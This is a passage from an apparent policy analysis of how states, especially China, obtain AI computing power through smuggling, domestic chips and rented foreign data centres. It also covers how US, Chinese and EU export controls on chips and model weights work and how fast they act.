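Smaller criminal cases suggest that smuggling can be slow and unreliable. Prosecutors say a fake property company in Florida sent 400 older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, but that police stopped two more shipments. In another case, three people allegedly started working together in May 2023 and ordered 750 servers for $170 million that October. The seller's checks blocked the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

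### Why scattered chips are not a cluster

Many of the smuggled chips, which total 660,000 H100e, probably went to separate buyers rather than into a few very large clusters. Press reports cited by Epoch describe dealers who sold dozens of chips a month, companies that ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and one order of 2,000.

When a cluster trains a model, each chip works on part of the data or part of the model. The chips must share their results before they can take the next step, so a slow connection leaves them waiting. In the rack that NVIDIA describes, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes a second to and from each chip, about 18 times as much as the chip's link to other racks. Even a 10 Gb/s connection between continents carries a fortieth of what the link between racks can. At that speed, sending one full set of 16-bit values for a model as large as Kimi K3 would take 75 minutes, but large training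 runs may need an exchange of that size every few seconds.

There are ways to exchange data less often, but the scattered machines in Prime Intellect's run mostly did work that each could do alone.

Separate batches of chips are still useful for smaller jobs. By the previous section's training-time formula, 2,000 H100s could in theory repeat a run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's in about 140 days, though repeating Grok 4's would take 20 years. An order of 300 H200s would make 37 servers, which could serve Kimi K3 to about 44,000 civil servants, by the estimate based on QuantTrio's test.

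A determined buyer could also combine many small lots in one building. This would take time, and chips from different generations don't work well together because the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The problem would be much smaller for the servers in the Supermicro case, if they reached China as alleged, because the scheme involved large numbers of similar machines. Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems, which would make a large smuggled cluster harder to keep running.

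### How far China's own chips replace imports

China can avoid some of these problems by making chips at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced about 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips add up to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100e for Nvidia's.

If Huawei's 2025 chips were about as powerful on average as its 2026 chips, it produced 470,000 H100e in 2025. This is almost the same as Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China that year. Both figures are uncertain, but smuggling may have added as much computing power in 2025 as Huawei, China's largest domestic producer.

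Some of Huawei's production also depends on foreign parts. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch expects about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use foreign memory, either stockpiled earlier or smuggled. Another 750,000 would use a slower type of memory, which makes them suitable for fewer tasks. A teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processor parts made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

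Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing, but if it grew enough, the chips themselves would become the bigger problem. Huawei's most powerful current chip does about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. American export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, and Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

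The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that legally importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these imports would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate.

China can build a large cluster despite Huawei's low share of world chip production. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a working data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, 170 megawatts of power for computing and a capital cost of 6.4 billion dollars. In theory, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. It has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, and it uses older Huawei chips, many of which probably contain foreign parts.

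Training on these chips would probably take longer than the calculation suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says this still needs technical scrutiny. If the claim is true, a Chinese developer can already train a large model without Nvidia's chips, though China still makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's.

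## Can a state use computing power abroad without moving it?

A country that can't buy enough chips, or can't power them, can rent chips that a company has already installed abroad and use them remotely. The renter finds a provider, signs a lease (often through a local company set up for the purpose), sends over its data and training program, trains the model and brings the weights home.

Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power abroad because American rules bar them from buying the best chips. They typically lease data centres whose owners and operators are not Chinese, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that American law allowed such leases, even in data centres inside the United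 States. That partly changed in November 2026, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Renting chips abroad saves time only if they are already running. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report about A201, a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and supply a large Chinese technology company. That company has to wait for the data centre to be built, as it would if it owned the site.

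### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

The best-documented case of renting is in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025). The report doesn't name the Chinese developer, and most of the details come from people involved in the developer's plans.

The developer first used the Malaysian data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its sellers then began checking more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought would attract less attention. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

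Meanwhile, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, knowing that major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. In early March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They split up the drives to avoid suspicion at customs. The year before, all the drives had travelled in one piece of luggage.

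The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips, which the engineers loaded onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. By the time the report appeared in mid-June, they had returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

They had chosen to fly because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. At 1 Gb/s it would have taken

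80 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days.

A two-month transfer would imply a rate of only 0.12 Gb/s. The developer may have had a slow international connection, or may have wanted to avoid a week of conspicuous traffic. If packing, flying and unloading took two days, carrying the data in suitcases was equivalent to sending it at 3.7 Gb/s.

Some outlets reported the shipment as sixty times larger than it was. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* lists each drive at 80 TB, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, but no ordinary hard drive held nearly 80 TB in 2025. Sending 4.8 petabytes at 1 Gb/s would take well over a year, so the error makes flying the drives look far more necessary than it was.

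| Step in the Malaysian case | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the data centre | None in 2025, as the developer was already a customer | Reported |
| Setting up a Malaysian company | A few months at most | Inferred from the dates |
| Preparing the data and program | More than eight weeks | Reported |
| Moving 80 TB | About two days by air, or 7.4 days at 1 Gb/s | Assumed; calculated |
| Loading the data and training | At most 14 weeks | Inferred from the dates |
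| Returning 500 GB of results over a network | 67 minutes at 1 Gb/s | Calculated |

The developer could have trained a capable model in fourteen weeks on these servers. If each server held eight chips about as powerful as H100s, the developer had 2,400 chips. By the training-time formula, those chips could do up to 8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5.

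Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Servers with AI chips were not controlled goods there, and the ministry said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

The Irish Times article says Chinese law also bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so they must adapt a model in China when they use a Chinese client's records. A ministry in any country would face a similar problem with secret data. Tan adds that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, need chips on site, but rented ones are good enough for training and intelligence analysis.

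### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

A few of the deals are public. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Most of the known customers are private companies, but Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

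Tan regards INF Tech's chips as enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That is true of the largest American models but not of the best Chinese ones. If a Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, INF Tech had the equivalent of 5,750 H100s. In theory, these could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's in seven weeks, though one the size of Grok 4's would take almost seven years. Tencent's 15,000 chips could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 13 months.

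Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms use abroad. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) therefore estimated the total by simulation. It used press reports and tender documents to give each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The simulation drew values at random from those ranges many times. The median total was equivalent to 1.03 million H100 chips, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, was the largest source of uncertainty.

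King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead estimated lower and upper limits. The reported deals added up to 670,000 H100e, which King took as the lower limit. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e that American companies had sold since 2022, then subtracted sales to China, sales to firms that don't rent out chips, and the computing power that the leading American AI developers use themselves, which left about 9 million. Chinese companies can't be renting all of that, because the providers have many other customers, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit.

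Two later estimates are close to ChinaTalk's first estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report, cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that expects Chinese companies' rented computing power to almost triple by the end of 2027. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* presented results from a new model.

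| Estimate | Rented computing power | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million H100e | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million H100e | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1 million H100e | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million H100e | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million H100e | About a fifth |

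ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's computing power that is rented abroad fell between April and November, even though its estimate of the amount rented rose, because its new model has a much larger total for China's computing power. Estimates of the amount rented are therefore more stable than the percentages that newspapers quote. A million H100e is a reasonable working figure for 2026, but it could be wrong by a factor of two. The estimates all draw on many of the same press reports. If the figure is about right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e.

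Rented chips are also more useful for training than the totals suggest, because they are often newer than the chips available in China and many sit together in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

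The delay in sending signals between China and a single rented cluster abroad doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using it for large training runs. The chips that exchange data during training are in the same building, and the engineers in China only send instructions and receive results. In April ChinaTalk had cited this delay as a reason to doubt that the companies could use rented chips this way.

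### What is known about Megaspeed

Some providers may do more than rent out chips. The Singapore company Megaspeed had, according to Bloomberg, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than inspectors could find. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting, says that Megaspeed soon bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

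At that time Megaspeed could legally let Chinese companies use those chips remotely, but not send the chips to China. American officials who visited a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre in September 2024 found some of the chips still in their boxes. This made the officials suspect that the company meant to ship the chips on, but they had no proof.

The US Commerce Department had opened an investigation that year. In June 2025 its agents and the Singapore authorities inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the two departments published an account of these events. The account announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former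 chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

The ownership is also in dispute. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) describes 7Road as owned by the Chinese government. Nvidia said in October 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that it had found no evidence of chips going to China. It did not explain why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. Megaspeed says it has obeyed American export rules.

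The public record establishes that Megaspeed bought a very large number of chips and that the United States has been investigating it for about two years. It does not establish that the company smuggled any chips to China, or which Chinese customers used the ones it kept. Inspectors can count the servers in a hall, but they need the provider's records to find out who is using them, and a renter can make even those records misleading by using several shell companies.

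### Moving away from a damaged data centre

A customer may also need to move a job from one foreign data centre to another at short notice. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon's account of two direct hits and one nearby strike, though some reports describe all three as direct hits.

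*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the facilities lost power and suffered structural damage, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks disrupted banking and payments.

Large cloud companies normally protect customers by running several separate sites in each region. If one fails, the others take over with their own copies of the data. According to Christian (2026), *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this arrangement failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

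According to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), by 3 March Amazon was advising customers in the Middle East to activate their disaster recovery plans, back up their data and move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. It gave priority to repairing the tools they needed for backup and migration. Customers whose only copies were in the damaged buildings could do little until those tools worked again.

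Amazon warned from the start that recovery would be slow because of the physical damage. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that services were still disrupted on 11 March, which would mean the first disruption lasted at least ten days. Drone activity then disrupted the Bahrain region again. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon told the news agency AFP on 24 March that this second disruption was continuing and that the company was helping customers move elsewhere. Amazon does not seem to have announced a date for full recovery or published how long its customers' moves took, so there is no measured time for a migration.

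A hypothetical case shows why those times must have varied so much. A ministry runs Kimi K3 on 40 rented servers in a region that comes under attack, and the model uses 100 TB of the ministry's records.

If the ministry keeps an up-to-date copy of everything in a second region and has 40 servers reserved there, it only has to load the model and redirect its users. Hyperstack's servers took 11 minutes to start Kimi K3, so the service could be back within about an hour.

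If a state has the servers but no backup copy, it can download the public weights again in about half an hour. Copying its own records from the damaged site would take 22 hours at 10 Gb/s if the site still has power and a working connection, and would be impossible if the drives burned.

If the ministry has the copy but no servers, it has to find 40 servers at the same time as everyone else leaving the region. AI chips are too expensive for providers to leave many of them idle, and many cloud regions have none. The ministry might wait weeks or months for enough of them. It might also need a change in the law to keep its records in another country, as Ukraine did.

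Reserving a second set of servers, which the ministry hopes never to use, roughly doubles its hardware costs. It would be cheaper to reserve five servers and serve only the most urgent users after an attack.

Training is easier to protect, because a few days' interruption usually does little harm. The program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers it needs to continue. A checkpoint often takes 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 14 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Sending that to another country takes about three hours at 10 Gb/s. A developer that sends a checkpoint abroad every day would lose at most about a day's work if a drone hit the cluster, though it would still need another cluster to continue training.

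### What the renter gives up

An owner with chips at home can keep using them after a dispute with the supplier, but a renter may lose access to all its chips at once, because the provider, the chip maker, the host country and the chip maker's government can each end the arrangement. Chinese customers have often signed five- to seven-year contracts, according to Tan, but these don't protect them from a new law.

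Chip makers can put pressure on data-centre operators even without a law. In November 2026 Nvidia told operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that refused would risk its supply of new chips.

The renters' reactions to the November licence rule are the best evidence of how much they depend on foreign chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of his company's next models (CNA, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign computing power (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas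 Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese AI Models*). These predictions come from companies that want the rule withdrawn, so they may be exaggerated.

The renter also gives up some secrecy. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they technically can. American law also lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries. A rented cluster in Malaysia is harder for Washington to inspect, but the Malaysian authorities could still search it or seize the disks. During training, those disks hold the data, the program and the unfinished weights, and the renter may have no other copy of the latest weights.

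DeepSeek, by contrast, trains its models in China on Nvidia chips that it bought before the American bans, and works with Huawei's engineers on future Chinese chips, according to the Irish Times article. No foreign government can switch that cluster off, but DeepSeek can't easily add newer Nvidia chips to it. A state starting now would also have to buy the hardware and find the electricity to run it before it could train anything.

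Many Chinese companies train models on rented Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly use Chinese chips at home to answer users' questions. If a company loses access to the foreign cluster after bringing a model's weights home, it keeps that model, but its next one is delayed.

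## What do export controls cover, and how fast do they act?

An export control is a law against sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The American controls on AI come mainly from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. In June 2026 the department used these regulations to make a company switch off two AI models worldwide within hours, but its rules on chips work much more slowly.

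### When sending a file is an export

Under US regulations, anyone who sends software or technology out of the country exports it, whether they send it on a disk or over the internet. An American developer that uploads a model's weights to a server in Abu Dhabi has therefore exported them. Whether it needed a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most ordinary software can go to most countries without one.

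An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's home country. Lawyers call it a deemed export. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

The regulations don't cover public material that anyone may pass on. A developer could therefore post a model's weights online for the whole world, including China, without an export licence, even if it needed one to send the same file privately to a Chinese company.

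Some encrypted transfers don't count as exports either. The sender has to keep the data encrypted all the way to the intended recipient, using approved methods, and must not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Under those conditions, a developer could back up its weights on a server in Ireland without exporting them. But giving someone the key, knowing that it will unlock controlled material, requires the same permission as sending the material itself. The exception probably wouldn't help a developer run a model abroad, because the chips there have to decrypt the weights.

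For a long time, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat using a computer in another country as an export. It took this view of cloud software in three advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also advised that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to its customer.

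### The weights control that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first American rule to restrict exports of the weights of leading closed models. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

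Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*). Shortly before that date, the new administration told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, 22 months after creating it.

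By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the control would have applied to Grok 4, whose training used five times the threshold amount of computing, but not to GPT-5, whose training used about two-thirds of it. A fixed threshold also covers fewer good models as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by November 2026.

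BIS never enforced the control, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It could only have slowed down people who apply for licences. A developer might have waited months for approval to install its model in a foreign ministry's data centre, but the control would not have delayed a spy who copied the same file without applying. The control list now has no entry for closed weights, though the Commerce Department can still write to a company to require a licence.

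### Licensed chips that Beijing kept out

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on chips. American companies still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but for some models BIS dropped its presumption of refusal and began to review applications case by case. Its rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January, the day it was published. Export rules are exempt from the notice and comment period that most American regulations go through, so BIS can change a control as soon as it has written the new text.

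The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is

990 × 16 = 15,840.

Nvidia's H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and is also within a separate limit on how fast a chip can read its memory. The company's newer Blackwell chips have roughly 2.5 times the H100's processing power, which puts them over the TPP limit.

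An exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order. For each model of chip, it can send China at most half the computing power it has delivered to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The chips can't go to military users, and the buyer has to check who uses them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have to cross the Pacific twice. The American government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

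If the buyer rents out the chips, one condition bars anyone from passing on weights trained on them to a user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing an open-weight model, as Chinese developers often do. BIS would notice a published model but might not be able to prove which chips it was trained on. BIS would probably never learn of a private copy, which could leave the data centre within minutes.

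Deliveries were slow to follow US approval. In March 2026 Nvidia said it had permission for only a small number of H200s and had recorded no revenue from them, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a Reuters report that the buyers held back on Chinese government advice. Washington's requirement that the chips pass through the United States may have contributed to that advice, since officials in Beijing reportedly feared the chips might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

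Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. This is consistent with another Reuters report, relayed by Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

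According to the same report, about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. At the assumed price they would be worth $18 billion, so most of them can't be among the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. If the number is right, their combined computing power is almost as great as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. By then, China's import policy restricted this one chip more tightly than American export law did.

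### Two models switched off in a day

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately.

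Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that let users find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

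The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown questions the letter's legal basis. BIS had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and its advisory opinions held that remote access was not an export. The letter relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner. By the end of June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the letter.

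The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Restoring access took nearly three weeks, although cutting it off had taken only hours. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. No licence requirement seems to have been needed.

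The order worked quickly because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. Every question from abroad went to machines run by the company or its cloud partners, so nobody had to find or seize copies. If Anthropic had installed a copy on a ministry's own server in Paris, the department could have banned updates and support, but the server would have kept running. The order would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had published the weights. The department also depended on the developer to obey. It has no comparable power over Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is already on servers in many countries.

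The order was also very imprecise, since Americans lost access to the models too. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their foreign staff might be using a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool that passed on their questions. A developer that checked its customers' nationality in advance could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, which might make the order easier for the government to keep in place.

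### The rule on rented chips

BIS released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

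Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", separate sites that a network joins into a single pool, so dividing chips among them doesn't avoid the rule. The rule also covers intermediaries, such as a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knew of the forbidden use.

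It is less clear whether BIS counts computing power separately for each Chinese customer in a data centre or adds it together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track it separately for each customer group. Holland & Knight's description refers to power provided to "companies", which could mean the total for all of them. A centre with ten unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 700 H100s, might be within the limit if they are counted separately but at almost ten times the limit if they are counted together.

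The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, according to National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for approved companies, but the other law firms list only the five countries. The UAE's position may not have changed much, because G42 already needed a licence for its chips in 2025.

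Existing data centres have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep providing that much computing power to Chinese companies. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026), a summary dated 3 December, gives the same threshold and conditions, so BIS seems to have left the rule unchanged in its first two weeks.

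BIS can't switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, so it treats a new use of them as a new transfer, for which the operator needs permission. An operator that ignores the deadline risks restrictions on future chip supplies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat is serious for a company planning to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

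The legal authority is also open to challenge. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by November. WilmerHale also notes that the new rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition an operator would break by carrying on after the 90 days. A court might therefore uphold the controls on new shipments but reject those on chips that operators already have.

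### What fits under the threshold

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each, or about 300 Blackwell chips, which would fill just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The old Diffusion Rule would have let any one buyer import more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

By the training-time formula, with each chip managing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run the size of Grok 4's would take

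5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.67 billion seconds, or about 53 years.

At 80 GB each, the same 750 H100s have 60 TB of memory, enough to hold 38 copies of Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file.

| Task for 750 chips | Calculated result |
|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 53 years |
| Training run the size of GPT-5's | 7 years |
| Training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's | 1 year |
| Training run the size of Kimi K2.5's | 7 months |
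| Copies of Kimi K3 that fit in memory | 38 on H100s, 67 on H200s |
| Civil servants served by a shrunken Kimi K3 | About 110,000, on H200s |

Working copies need spare memory, so the practical number is lower. The allowance would support 23 copies if each used 32 H100s, as Hyperstack's did, or 46 if each used two H200 servers. The H200 has much more memory than the H100 but counts the same under the rule, because TPP measures only processing performance. A customer that wants to run models rather than train them can therefore run more copies within its allowance by choosing chips with more memory.

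All the larger known leases exceed the threshold. The Chinese developer that flew its data to Malaysia rented about three times the threshold amount of computing power, assuming its chips were similar to H100s. INF Tech rented about eight times the threshold and Tencent about fifty times. A developer that stayed under the limit could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 in one place, but training would take seven months, and by then the model would be well behind newer ones.

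A company could run separate copies of a finished model in ten unconnected data centres, each just under the threshold, and assign different customers to each. It would have to keep the sites apart, because Katten lists balancing work or replicating data between them among the things that can make them "linked". A developer can't divide a large training run among unconnected sites in this way.

The rule has an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content. This could help a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app recommends videos. However, Katten notes that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exception, because it suggests that existing operators of such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

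### Chinese and European controls

China also controls technology exports. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in any sale. Under China's rules, officials have 30 working days to decide whether a company may negotiate the export of a restricted technology, and another 15 to approve the signed contract. Together, the two reviews can take about nine weeks, or longer if officials ask for more information.

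So far, Chinese developers have published many of their best models, and their government has let them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this could change, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A ban on publication could immediately stop the release of the next Kimi model, but every state that had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it.

Beijing's control over imports has had a larger effect, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the American rule on rented chips came out, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

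The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation also counts sending a file abroad as an export, along with making controlled software or technology available online to someone outside the Union. Unlike the American rules, it generally doesn't count showing technology to a foreign employee in Europe. Material in the public domain is exempt. National governments issue the licences, so waiting times vary by country.

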